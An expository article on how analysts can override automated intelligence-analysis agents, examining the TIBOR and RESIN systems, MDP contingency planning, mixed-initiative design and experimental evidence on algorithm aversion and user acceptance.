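# Human overrides of automated analysis agents: acceptance, contingency plans and control

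## Automated analysis, planned actions and kinds of override

An automated analysis agent is a program that helps a person, called the analyst, answer a question from a large body of data. The agent makes some of the decisions, such as which source to search, which tool to run on the results, and when to stop. The analyst may disagree with one of these decisions and override it, which means setting the agent's choice aside so that something else happens.

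In their 2007 paper *TIBOR*, about an agent of that name, Liu, Raja and Vaidyanath argued in two sentences for letting analysts direct a search by hand or override the agent's actions. They said that analysts would need this control before their profession would accept the agent, and that the agent would cope because its plan already contained instructions for unexpected events. Support for one of these claims does little for the other, because acceptance is a question about people, while whether a plan survives interference is mostly a question about mathematics.

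### The analyst's two loops

Much of the research on analysts' work starts from a model by Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card of the Palo Alto Research Center. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006), written for the US Office of Naval Research, describes the model and a study in which the researchers interviewed intelligence analysts about past assignments. The model has two loops. In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it, reads it and extracts what seems useful. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds a mental model that best fits the evidence.

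An analyst might want to know whether a certain freighter called at a certain port in March. Searching port records and putting the promising entries in a folder is foraging. *Visual Thinking Design Patterns* (VTDP), a University of New Hampshire guide, explains that Pirolli and Card call this folder the "shoebox". Deciding that the gaps in the records fit a ship travelling under a false name is sensemaking. The analyst then goes back with that idea to look for satellite images. Pirolli stresses that analysts work both from data up to theory and from theory down to data, in whatever mix suits the case. He also calls the model "notional", and the interview study includes a warning that intelligence work varies too much for easy generalisation.

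The model describes human analysts. *Human-Computer Collaboration for Visual Analytics* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which sorts the field's models by what they cover, lists it as having no place for software that acts. Which of the analyst's choices a program could make is therefore a separate question. The National Academies' *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (2019) lists an analyst's daily tasks: keeping an inventory of questions, setting up searches, and filtering, reading, judging and cataloguing what comes in. Searching, filtering and cataloguing, all part of the foraging loop, are the obvious candidates for automation. Liu and colleagues automated choices of that sort. Their agent decides which sources to gather data from, how to process the data and how to display the results, but it is given the hypotheses.

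That boundary has since moved. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) describes a trial in which language models and novice human analysts did the same sensemaking task, forming hypotheses about possible terrorist activity from ten documents. Commercial research agents now plan, search and write up their findings in one run. By contrast, Stähle, Jansen op de Haar and colleagues (2025), in *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics*, reviewed 90 visual analysis systems containing 207 human and software agents, and found that the software agents had little autonomy.

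### Controllers and policies

The controller is the part of an analysis system that chooses the next action. Liu and colleagues built theirs on a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choices with uncertain results. An MDP has a set of states $S$, each describing a possible situation (what the search has found, how many minutes remain), and a set of actions $A$. A probability function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A reward function $R$ scores each step, for instance by how much it adds to the quality of the evidence. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the system reached that state.

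A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for each state it covers. Its value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward one can expect from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$ to the end. The best achievable value, $V^*(s)$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + V^*(s')\bigr]$$

For each action $a$, the equation adds the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to the value of continuing optimally from $s'$. It weights that sum by the probability of landing in $s'$ and adds up the results over all possible next states. It then selects the action with the highest total. (Liu and colleagues print the equation without the $a$ under "max", but the meaning is the same.) Many textbook versions also reduce future rewards by a discount factor. This version omits the factor and doesn't need it, because the sum of rewards stops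 at the deadline.

Everything to the right of "max" has a name of its own, the action value:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + V^*(s')\bigr]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the best policy afterwards. It has a value for every available action, including those the controller would not choose, so it is the natural quantity to use when someone else chooses the action.

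In the freighter example, with invented numbers, thirty minutes remain. Studying satellite images would take all thirty and yield 5 points of evidence on average. Searching the port records takes ten minutes. With probability 0.6, the search finds an entry worth 2 points that names a berth, which makes the remaining twenty minutes worth 7 more. With probability 0.4, it finds nothing, and the remaining time is worth 1 point. So $Q(s,\text{records}) = 0.6 \times (2+7) + 0.4 \times (0+1) = 5.8$, against $Q(s,\text{images}) = 5$. A greedy controller, which maximizes only the immediate reward, would choose the images because the records search yields just 1.2 points on average in its ten minutes. The best policy starts with the records because finding an entry would make the remaining time more valuable.

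A schedule is a fixed list of actions, such as searching the records and then examining the berth. Unlike a schedule, a policy also has an action for the case where the records are blank. Such a branch, worked out before the search begins, is called a contingency plan. A stored policy's coverage is the set of states for which it has an action. In a state outside that coverage, the controller must replan, which means computing a new plan from the state it has reached.

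Some present-day controllers work differently. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) presents a research agent built on a language model and also uses the term "policy", but that policy came from training, not from solving a Bellman equation over a list of states. Nobody can look up the branch for a given state before the agent reaches it. The 2007 argument is about computed policies, and applying it to trained ones requires a further argument.

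### Mixed initiative

Liu and colleagues call their agent "mixed-initiative", meaning that the user's contributions affect how the work goes. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the term to Carbonell, who applied it in 1970 to a teaching program that held a dialogue with students. Researchers in planning and in user interfaces adopted it in the 1990s.

*TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) describes an assistant that helped a manager route trains between American cities. It worked in a cycle of four steps: settle which goal is under discussion, collect constraints, propose a solution as soon as one is available, and let the manager criticise, correct or accept it. Ferguson and colleagues weakened the route planner so that people would have to step in. They also analysed an hour of conversation between two people solving problems together,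 and found that only 23 per cent of the utterances suggested courses of action, while 25 per cent evaluated or compared options. They doubted that real users ever have the complete goal that traditional planners need to produce a complete plan.

*Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Hearst, 1999) recalls well-publicised debates among interface researchers between advocates of full automation and advocates of user control. It proposes mixed initiative as a way past them, with each party contributing what it does best when it is most useful. Hearst became interested in the subject through AIDE, a program that suggested steps in a statistical analysis and took guidance from the user about what to do next. AIDE is thus a fairly close forerunner of the automated analysis agents discussed here.

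The best-known statement is Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example is LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to make calendar appointments. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment from the text of a message. It weighed the benefit of wanted help against the disruption of an unwanted offer, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. One of Horvitz's twelve principles is that users should be able to start and stop the service directly, because a system that acts under uncertainty will sometimes decide badly and the user needs a way to correct it. This argument treats overrides as error correction, so it would hold even if users were happy to accept a program they could not stop.

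Researchers still disagree about what makes a system mixed-initiative. Jiang and Arkin require that each side have the authority to seize the initiative from the other, and they complain that in many so-called mixed-initiative robots only the human can. An analysis agent that the analyst can overrule, but which can never overrule the analyst, would not meet their definition. A looser definition, under which either the person or the software may take the next step or direct the other, suits the 2007 argument better. Under either definition, mixed-initiative systems were slow to reach users. The organisers of a 2005 workshop at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning and scheduling, wrote that few successful ones were in use, and they listed user acceptance among the open challenges.

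### What counts as an override

An override is any human act that makes the system do something other than what the controller chose. Humans can override the controller in several ways, which require different things of it.

Suppose the controller is about to search the port records. The analyst may simply refuse, which is a veto. The controller must then find another action by itself, often without any information about what was wrong with the first. Ferguson and colleagues noted that people's reasons for rejecting a plan may never become explicit to the system. The analyst may instead order the satellite images, which is a substitution. A user of TRAINS-95 made a substitution when the program drew a route through Cincinnati and reported construction delays there. The user told it to go by way of Charleston and Buffalo.

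In a redirection, the analyst changes the goal, the hypothesis or the deadline, for example by telling the agent to forget about March and find out who owns the ship. This may change the next action and every action after it. Designers of current research agents give this kind of override a lot of attention. One design goal of *InterDeepResearch* (2026) is to let users add requirements or shift the focus of a search without starting again. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents on tasks where the user's later messages are essential, so an agent that misses any of them is working towards the wrong answer. *SteerSearch* (2026) identifies a fault called answer-target anchoring, in which an agent gathers evidence for the new request but then answers the old question. This can happen even if every search the agent runs after the change is the right one. A substitution can't cause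 this fault because it leaves the question unchanged.

In a full takeover, the analyst temporarily makes every choice instead of the controller. Liu and colleagues also ask for this, requiring that analysts be able to direct a search manually.

Existing systems make roughly these distinctions. *AdaLens* (2026), which describes a tool for supervising long data analyses, separates steering of intentions (focus on this, ignore that, elaborate here) from control of execution (create, launch, pause, modify or terminate a line of work). Steering is redirection. Terminating a line of work is close to a veto, and modifying one falls somewhere between substitution and redirection, depending on how much the analyst rewrites. People can also use one kind of override without using another. In the project recorded in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), humans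 redirected the agent without substituting their own work. They amended the research brief several times, once to steer the agent away from fine-tuning settings and towards structural changes, but left every choice of hypothesis, setting and code to the agent.

Three similar arrangements are easy to confuse with overrides. One is approval in advance, where the controller proposes an action and takes it only if the analyst agrees. If the analyst does not respond, the action does not happen, whereas it would go ahead if the analyst had only a power to override. Saying no has much the same effect under both arrangements, so the difference matters when the analyst is busy or inattentive.

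If the software only recommends actions and a person carries them out, ignoring a recommendation is not an override, because the software never had control. The relevant measure for such advice is the adherence level, the probability that the person follows a recommendation instead of their usual practice. Liu and colleagues blur this distinction a little by writing of overriding actions that the control mechanism has "suggested".

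The last kind of override is an emergency stop, which halts the system and puts nothing in place of what it was doing. Many current agents have a milder control. In *AgentScope 1.0* (2025), a toolkit for building agents, an interruption pauses the agent, which may then resume, revise its work or change course. A pause is not an override if the agent resumes as before, but it does use up time, and when there is a deadline, the controller's own best action may be different after the pause. A question is not an override either. *Apodex 1.1* answers a user's query about progress briefly while the work continues.

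### Two hard cases

Suppose the analyst finds the evidence that the freighter used a false name weak, and lowers the system's confidence in that hypothesis without changing any planned action. This can easily happen in the design of Liu and colleagues, because the user's interactions help determine the system's confidence. The change may well lead to a different search, since the controller may turn to gathering evidence for a competing hypothesis when belief in it rises. This raises the question of whether lowering the confidence counts as an override.

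Revising the system's confidence should not count as redirection, or every piece of information an analyst supplies would count. The analyst has reported something about the evidence, which moves the system to a different state of the same problem, and the controller then chooses for that state as it always would. Redirection gives the controller a different problem. Shortening the deadline is harder to classify because the time remaining is normally part of the state, but the analyst who does so is still giving an instruction, not reporting a finding. The definition cannot catch an analyst who insincerely lowers the confidence to force a search that the controller would not otherwise run. This is redirection in substance, but in the system's log it would look exactly like an honest opinion.

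Suppose the controller proposes a search, gets no answer, and drops the proposal. LookOut behaved like this. If the user did not respond, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a wait whose length depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want help. Both systems treat silence as refusal, but the analyst may have read the proposal and decided against it, or may have been on the telephone. An override requires a human act, so a timeout is better classified as approval in advance that never came. The designer's default determined the outcome. If the default had been to run the search after a minute's silence, the search would have gone ahead, also without an override.

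### The argument in premises

With these terms the argument of 2007 runs as follows.

1. Analysts will accept an automated controller if they can override it.
2. A policy computed from an MDP contains contingency plans: it has actions for many states besides the expected ones.
3. These contingency plans absorb overrides. After an override the system is in some state, and the policy already has an action for it.
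4. Therefore the analyst can stay in charge without spoiling the plan.

Liu and colleagues assert the substance of the first three, and the fourth is what the design would achieve if they were right. Premise 1 is a little stronger than their wording. They say that analysts must have the power to override the agent if they are to accept it, which makes that power necessary but not necessarily sufficient. Premise 2 is close to true by definition, although how many states a given policy covers is a matter of fact. Premise 3 seems most likely to hold for a substitution that the model already lists among its actions, and least likely for redirection, which can change the rewards used to compute the policy. The conclusion also depends on what "in charge" means, since an analyst may be able to override the agent but lack the time, information or skill to know when to do so.

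## TIBOR and RESIN: the analysis agents in which the argument was made

Liu and colleagues built TIBOR (short for "time-bounded reasoning") at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They wanted TIBOR to do the foraging half of an analyst's work, while STAB, a program from Ashok Goel's group at Georgia Tech, did the sensemaking half. *Introspective Self-Explanation in Analytical Agents*, a workshop paper by Raja and Goel, described the two programs together in May 2007, six months before the TIBOR paper came out. It already contains both sentences about overrides, almost word for word.

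Neither paper argues for the two sentences at length. Their plausibility depends on how the agent represents a task, because an override that is harmless in one representation may not fit in another.

### From a hypothesis to an action

STAB works on news stories from an invented American town. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory produced the data set of over a thousand stories for a research contest. Goel, Morse and colleagues extracted the facts and events by hand before feeding them to STAB (*Introspective Self-Explanations for Report Generation in Intelligence Analysis*). The program compares each event with stored patterns of criminal activity. A broken window fits two of these patterns, robbing a store and destroying property. The robbery pattern predicts that someone took money and the other predicts that nobody did, so a later report of stolen money eliminates the property-destruction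 hypothesis.

TIBOR looks for evidence for or against the hypotheses that STAB proposes. The two programs communicate through a blackboard, a shared database where specialised programs, called knowledge sources, post their results and respond to each other's. In TIBOR's design, the knowledge sources include STAB itself, databases of images, video, text and electronic transactions, and the tools for viewing them. The blackboard has four levels: goal, hypothesis, concept and data. A concept is something the agent can search for, such as a broken window. New data change the confidence in a concept, which in turn changes the confidence in the hypothesis above it.

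STAB posts hypotheses and their concepts on the blackboard. A second program reads the concepts and generates a task structure that lists the different ways of getting evidence about them. A solver then turns this structure into an MDP, computes the best policy for the deadline (which either the user or STAB can set) and prescribes an action. Finally, the output of the tools and the user's interactions determine the confidence in each concept, which goes back on the blackboard.

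When the controller switches to a competing hypothesis, it presumably needs a new task structure and a new policy, so TIBOR's design did not rely entirely on stored contingency plans. This was still unimplemented in 2007. The working version had the task structures, the MDP solver and one image browser, but the team had not yet integrated the blackboard.

The task structures are written in Taems, a language that Decker and Lesser developed in the 1990s for describing tasks. (Raja had written a master's thesis on contingency analysis in an earlier Taems scheduler, Design-to-Criteria.) A Taems structure is a tree with the whole task at the top, subtasks below it, and methods at the bottom, which are the actions the agent can take. Every method has one probability distribution for its duration and another for its quality, a deliberately abstract number for how much the method contributes to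 the task. Each task above the methods has a rule for combining the qualities of what is below it.

### Robbing a store

The worked example, Rob_A_Store, is the task of finding evidence for STAB's robbery hypothesis. It has two subtasks, Break_Window and Take_Money, and its quality is the sum of theirs. In each subtask, a tool displays the relevant images and then the user examines them. Each of these steps can use either a quick, low-quality method or a slow, high-quality one, so there are eight methods in all, and a complete run uses four. Under a rule called "enables", the user's examination is worthless until the display has succeeded, because the user can't examine images that haven't loaded.

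Liu and colleagues give full numbers for one method, the user's careful examination of the images about money. Its quality is 20 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so 16 on average. It takes 26 time units with probability 0.4 and 36 with probability 0.6. If 40 units remain when the agent reaches this point, the examination will certainly finish, and its expected quality stays at 16. If 30 remain, it will finish with probability 0.4. Assuming that work finished after the deadline has zero quality, the expected quality falls to $0.4 \times 16 = 6.4$, and a quick look that was certain to finish with a quality of 8 would be the better choice.

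The policy therefore specifies different actions for the same point in the search, depending on how long the earlier steps took. These branches are the contingency plans in the 2007 argument. The team had not yet collected real figures for them, and planned to do so by studying how people use the tools.

In this structure, examining images is one of the methods, so the controller decides whether the analyst should take a quick look or a careful one. The quality of that look is a matter of chance, like the loading time of an image. The policy has branches for an analyst who works slowly or finds little, but nothing in the structure represents an analyst who disagrees with the controller.

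The model was designed with tools and deadlines in mind, and some ordinary overrides fit it badly. Suppose the controller displays the broken window at low resolution, and the analyst finds the picture too blurred and asks for the sharp one. The rule for combining the two display methods is "exactly one": the display has the quality of whichever method ran, provided that only one of them has any quality. Read literally, running the second method after the first would reduce the display's quality to nothing. More likely, the solver would never offer the second method once the first had succeeded, so the policy would have no branch for the analyst's request. A rule that took the better of the two results would solve this problem, but it would give the solver more states to work through.

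How much quality a veto removes also depends on these rules. Suppose the analyst refuses every search about the money. The November version of Rob_A_Store adds the qualities of the two subtasks, so the agent loses only the quality from the money subtask. The version that Raja and Goel printed in May takes the minimum of the two, so the same refusal leaves the agent with zero, whatever it finds out about the window. The minimum is arguably the better account of the evidence, because a broken window by itself fits vandalism just as well as robbery. With the sum, skipping something lowers the quality much less. Neither paper discusses the choice between the two rules.

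### The control panel and the two sentences

An analyst would override TIBOR through its control panel, a window beside the image browser. The panel's "current view" shows the decisions that the system and the user have made, and its "future view" offers choices among data sources, analysis tools, visualization tools and hypotheses. The panel also lists the methods that have run, with the quality and duration of each, and gives the total quality and time used so far. Two buttons open the task structure and the MDP with its best policy. The panel can shrink to a small form that Liu and colleagues call the "precognitive" mode.

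This gives someone deciding whether to intervene a fair amount of information. The future view even includes hypotheses, so the design seems to let the user redirect the analysis as well as substitute a different action. Liu and colleagues do not explain what the controller does when the user picks something other than the policy's choice. They discuss this only in the two sentences at the end of their account of how the policy prescribes an action.

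According to the first sentence, analysts must be able to direct a search manually or override the controller's actions "in order for this automated agent to be accepted by the analyst community". The paper contains no interview, survey or citation to support this claim about the profession. The team drew on Pirolli and Card's study of analysts for the two loops, but not for what analysts will accept. The claim is also only about having the ability to override, so it would still hold if analysts insisted on that ability and then hardly ever used it.

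In the second sentence, Liu and colleagues predict that the policy's contingency plans "will allow the control system to adjust dynamically to such overrides". They later use nearly the same words to describe how the policy adjusts to the deadline and to the way execution turns out. The meaning there is clear, because the policy has branches for slow tools and poor images. In the earlier sentence they extend the idea from chance events to human decisions without giving an argument.

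The argument that the controller can adjust to overrides still has some merit. An analyst who insists on a slow method leaves the controller with less time, much as a slow tool would, and the policy chooses its next action based on the time left and the quality gained, regardless of who caused the delay. This works as long as the analyst's choice leads to a state that the solver has already considered. If "adjust" means only that the controller has something to do next, the claim is modest. It can't mean that overrides are harmless, because the policy was already choosing the action with the highest expected quality, and replacing that action with a worse one lowers the expected quality as calculated by the model.

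Raja and Goel apparently did not notice that an override can also help analysts make the errors their agent was designed to counteract. They designed STAB to counteract three errors that psychologists have found in intelligence analysts: losing track of competing explanations, settling too early on one of them, and then looking for data that support it. An analyst who has settled on robbery and overrides a search that might support vandalism is using the override to make the second and third errors. Overruling an agent therefore risks more when more of its value lies in correcting the analyst.

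### The experiment with fixed schedules

Liu and colleagues tested the policy in simulation. They made six task structures, all variations on Rob_A_Store, each with its own deadline, from 10 time units (tight) to 85 (loose). They ran the policy and a fixed schedule ten times each on every structure and compared the average quality.

| Deadline | Fixed schedule | MDP policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
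| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 33.2 | 47.6 | 14.4 |
| 32 | 34.4 | 60.6 | 26.2 |
| 46 | 58.8 | 88.6 | 29.8 |
| 68 | 85.6 | 103.6 | 18 |
| 85 | 107.6 | 107.6 | 0 |

The policy did better and used more of the available time at every deadline except the last, and all five differences in performance are statistically significant. At the last deadline, 85, both approaches had time for all four high-quality methods, so the policy could not improve the result. Each row is a fair comparison, but comparing rows does not show the effect of the deadline alone, because the team also changed the probabilities from one structure to the next. The changes must have been large, since with the figures printed for the worked example, the four high-quality methods take 92 or 94 units in six runs out of ten and would miss a deadline of 85.

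The fixed schedule was a weak baseline. Its result at deadline 10 was zero because its first method, the high-quality display of the window, takes longer than ten units, so the schedule never started. A schedule drawn up for ten units would surely have begun with the quick display, although Liu and colleagues describe theirs as the one with the highest possible quality for the deadline. At deadline 46 the schedule ran the high-quality display and examination of the window and then stopped. The policy ran the same display and then the quick versions of the other three methods, so it also obtained evidence about the money.

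A fixed list could have contained the same four methods, so at least part of the policy's advantage at the deadline of 46 seems to come from picking faster methods, which requires no branching. Comparing the policy with the best fixed list for each deadline would have isolated the value of the contingency plans, which are supposed to deal with overrides. The experiment does support the more limited conclusion that the solver can fit a search to a deadline much better than a schedule that always prioritizes high quality.

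None of the runs contained an override. The team could easily have tested the second sentence without analysts. In some of the simulated runs, they could have replaced the policy's choice with another method, at random or by a rule, and measured how much quality the policy lost compared with the fixed schedule under the same interference. Testing the first sentence would have required real analysts, and the paper does not measure whether anyone accepted the agent.

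### RESIN and the disputed answer

*A Blackboard-based Approach towards Predictive Analytics* (Yue, Raja and colleagues, 2009) presented RESIN, a "resource-bounded information gathering" agent that extended TIBOR. RESIN kept TIBOR's Taems structures and MDP solver, and this time the blackboard was part of the working system. It also had human users.

RESIN's main task was to name the group behind a terrorist attack. The user posts a partial record of an incident, and the agent compares it with past incidents in the Global Terrorism Database. In the worked example, the record describes an assassination with explosives in the Middle East or North Africa in 1992 that targeted a political party and killed two people. The policy first runs a standard machine-learning program that builds a decision tree from 100 past incidents. The tree gives Fatah a confidence of 0.75 and Hezbollah 0.25. The policy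 then opens a map and a timeline of each group's attacks. The user studies each display and enters a confidence in each answer.

RESIN combines the three sources in a weighted sum. With $D$ for the decision tree, $M$ for the user's confidence after seeing the map and $T$ for the user's confidence after seeing the timeline, the score of a group in the example is

$$C = 0.6\,D + 0.2\,M + 0.2\,T$$

The user enters 0.9 for Fatah after the map and 0.7 after the timeline, which shows that Fatah carried out more assassinations than Hezbollah in 1992. Fatah's score is $0.45 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.77$. Hezbollah's is 0.31, and RESIN's answer is Fatah. (The two scores add up to more than 1, so they are not probabilities.)

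In the experiment, users could enter anything from -0.9, for strong disagreement, to 0.9, for strong agreement. If the user in the example had entered -0.9 for Fatah both times, Fatah's score would have dropped to $0.45 - 0.18 - 0.18 = 0.09$. Hezbollah would then have won even without the user's support, because the decision tree alone gave it 0.15. With two candidates and these weights, if the tree's confidence in its favourite exceeds 0.8, the user must also support the other group to overturn the result.

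Voting on an answer is different from overriding an action. A user who enters -0.9 after seeing the map is reporting on the evidence, like the analyst who lowered their confidence in the freighter's false name. The entry doesn't refuse the map or stop the policy from opening the timeline next. To override an action in RESIN, the user would have to refuse the decision tree, for example, or demand the timeline before the map. Yue and colleagues say that the control panel lets analysts control the agent at every step, that users can carry out the tasks manually with the visual tools, and that they can "revise or even dispute" the agent's suggestions. Of these powers, only revising or disputing suggestions is part of the experiment as they describe it.

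Ten users took part, but Yue and colleagues do not say whether any of them were analysts. The training set had 2,700 incidents and the test set had ten, with deadlines from 30 to 70 time units. As with TIBOR, they compared the MDP policy with a fixed schedule, which here always used the high-quality version of each display and user interaction. The policy improved performance on correct predictions by 10.31 per cent at deadline 40, 7.07 per cent at 50 and 11.53 per cent at 60, all statistically significant gains. There was little difference at 30, where the solver could find no better policy than the schedule, or at 70, where there was time to complete the whole schedule. Yue and colleagues conclude that the policy outperforms the schedule "throughout our entire task set", which somewhat overstates these results.

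These gains come from using the policy instead of the schedule. They don't show whether letting people dispute the machine helped, because users entered their confidence under both. Testing that would require a third condition in which RESIN answered from the decision tree alone, or at least a count of how often users turned a wrong answer into a right one and how often they did the reverse, but Yue and colleagues report neither.

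Their other experiment forecast the number of attacks, and users had no role in it. They fitted a standard time-series model to 312 months of worldwide data and predicted the twelve months of 1997 with an average error of about 15.5 per cent. Forecasts for single regions, which were based on only 27 yearly figures, were much less accurate. For the Middle East and North Africa in 1997, the method predicted about 195 attacks, but there were 554.

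The team's account of what wins analysts over also changed in these years. In 2007 it was the ability to override the agent. In 2009, Yue and colleagues called a clear explanation of the agent's decisions "the key" to gaining and keeping the analyst's trust, and said the power to dispute suggestions also helps. Goel and colleagues, writing the same year, were confident that analysts would value agents that help them avoid common biases on hard tasks. Raja is an author of all these papers. The three ideas are plausible and compatible, but each would give a designer different priorities, and the team published no measurements to help choose between them.

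Two shorter papers on RESIN complete the series. The abstract of *The Role of Blackboard-Based Reasoning and Visual Analytics in RESIN´s Predictive Analysis* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2008) describes a mixed-initiative interface and an agent that adapts to deadlines and to its problem-solving context. The abstract of *Predictive Analytics Using a Blackboard-Based Reasoning Agent* (Yue, Raja and Ribarsky, 2010) describes an evaluation of the advantages and challenges of prediction in intelligence analysis. Neither abstract mentions a test of overrides. Abstracts can omit experiments, but the research group's own project summary, DAIR Lab's *RESIN*, also suggests that overrides were not tested. It describes two evaluations, the study with ten users and the forecast of attacks in 1997.

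## Whether the power to override makes analysts accept a controller

The TIBOR and RESIN teams never measured acceptance, so evidence for the first premise must come from studies of other people and other software. Psychologists have tested whether people will rely on a statistical formula, and whether they rely on it more when they can change its answers. There is also a detailed account of MAPGEN, a program that NASA staff used to make plans for two Mars rovers, which they could then edit.

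### Four meanings of acceptance

Analysts can "accept" a controller in four senses. Stated trust is the confidence they report in it. Willingness to adopt means choosing to work with it when they could work without it. Actual use means running it day to day, which may depend more on their employer than on their opinion of it. Following the advice means letting the controller's choices stand.

An analyst could praise the agent in a questionnaire and still search port records by hand. Another could run it every day because the agency requires it, but overrule half of its searches. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants using a decision tool overrode its recommendations 71 per cent of the time.

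The 2007 claim that a profession will not accept an agent it cannot overrule is mainly about whether people are willing to adopt the agent. Frequent overriding is not evidence against it. People do not always choose the forecaster they say they trust, so high stated trust supports the claim only indirectly.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a statistical one that forecasts better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency and found that it arises partly because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing either make mistakes.

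In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the paid round, one group practised on 15 students and saw their own errors, one group saw the model's errors, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more students would depend entirely on their own forecasts or entirely on the model's.

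Human forecasters' errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's on this task, and 90 to 97 per cent larger on a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied people's experience, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 83 per cent of them saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

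The confidence ratings moved in the same direction. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the first study's control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human.

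Users of an analysis agent would see many apparent errors. In the freighter example, the best policy starts by searching the port records, and that search finds nothing four times in ten. An analyst who counts each blank result as a mistake by the controller will lose confidence in it, even though it chose correctly every time.

One of the five studies suggests that lack of control is at most part of the reason people avoid a model after seeing it err. In it, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of a stranger who had taken part earlier. They had no control under either option, yet seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it. People were more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, which suggests some attachment to their own judgement, but Dietvorst and colleagues warn against comparing separate experiments.

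### How much freedom people need

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high school students on a mathematics test. Participants could use a model's forecasts or their own, and they knew that the model's were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. The first study had 288 participants in a laboratory and the second had 816 online.

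| Study | Permitted changes | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32% | – |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.29 |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 4.71 |
| 2 | None | 47% | – |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% | 5.00 |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% | 2.61 |
| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% | 1.33 |

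The freedom to replace ten forecasts outright is the closest of these to an override, and specifically to a substitution. The other groups could only adjust the model's forecasts by a limited amount. Allowing adjustments of up to two percentiles raised adoption by 21 percentage points, almost as much as allowing ten, even though two percentiles is small compared with the average error of 17.5. People did not use the full adjustment they were allowed.

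These results refute the strictest form of the premise, at least for the people in these studies. A third to a half of them chose a model they could not change, so the power to change it was not necessary for acceptance. It was not sufficient either, because roughly a quarter to a third rejected the model even when they had that power. Still, some freedom to change the forecasts raised the share of adopters by 21 to 44 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to anyone trying to introduce a tool to a profession.

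Whether letting people adjust a model's forecasts improves accuracy depends on the alternative. In both studies, the groups that could change the forecasts made smaller errors than the group that could not, because more of them chose to use the model. In the first round of a third study, 818 people online had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to ten percentiles, or adjust them freely, depending on their group. The unchanged forecasts were significantly more accurate than the freely adjusted ones. They were also slightly more accurate than those with limited adjustments, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

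In the second round, people chose their own method. The average error was 17.90 percentiles for those who adjusted the model within the limit, 18.20 for those who used it unadjusted, 20.25 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.50 for those who ignored it. These differences may partly reflect who chose which method. But people offered limited adjustment also did better overall than people offered free adjustment, and participants did not choose which offer they received.

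Participants were about as satisfied with limited adjustment as with unlimited adjustment, and their forecasts were more accurate when adjustment was limited. TIBOR's designers promised analysts unlimited adjustment. Searches differ from forecasts, however, because an override in a search uses up time and changes which actions are worth taking later, whereas changing one student's forecast doesn't affect the next student's. It is also unclear what a limit of ten percentiles would correspond to in a search. One possibility is to permit any substitution whose action value is close enough to the best. With a margin of one point, the analyst in the freighter example could insist on the satellite images, which are worth 5, compared with 5.8 for the records. It is unknown whether analysts would be as content with such a limit as the forecasters were with theirs.

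### Replications and reviews

The effect of adjustment has been replicated on a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. One group could not change the model's predictions, another could change them by up to 50 bicycles, and a third could use them freely. About half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used each piece of information. The power to adjust made people significantly more likely to choose the model, while the graphs produced only a modest increase that was not significant. Only the 180 or so people in the two restricted groups had to choose whether to use the model, so the study could have been too small to detect a moderate effect of the graphs.

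Other research casts doubt on whether people have a general aversion to algorithms that needs overcoming. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?* points out that most studies using the judge-advisor design, in which participants receive advice and then give their own final answer, find either this result or no difference. This may be because participants in that design always have the last word, which would suggest that control matters. It may also be because they have seldom seen the algorithm fail.

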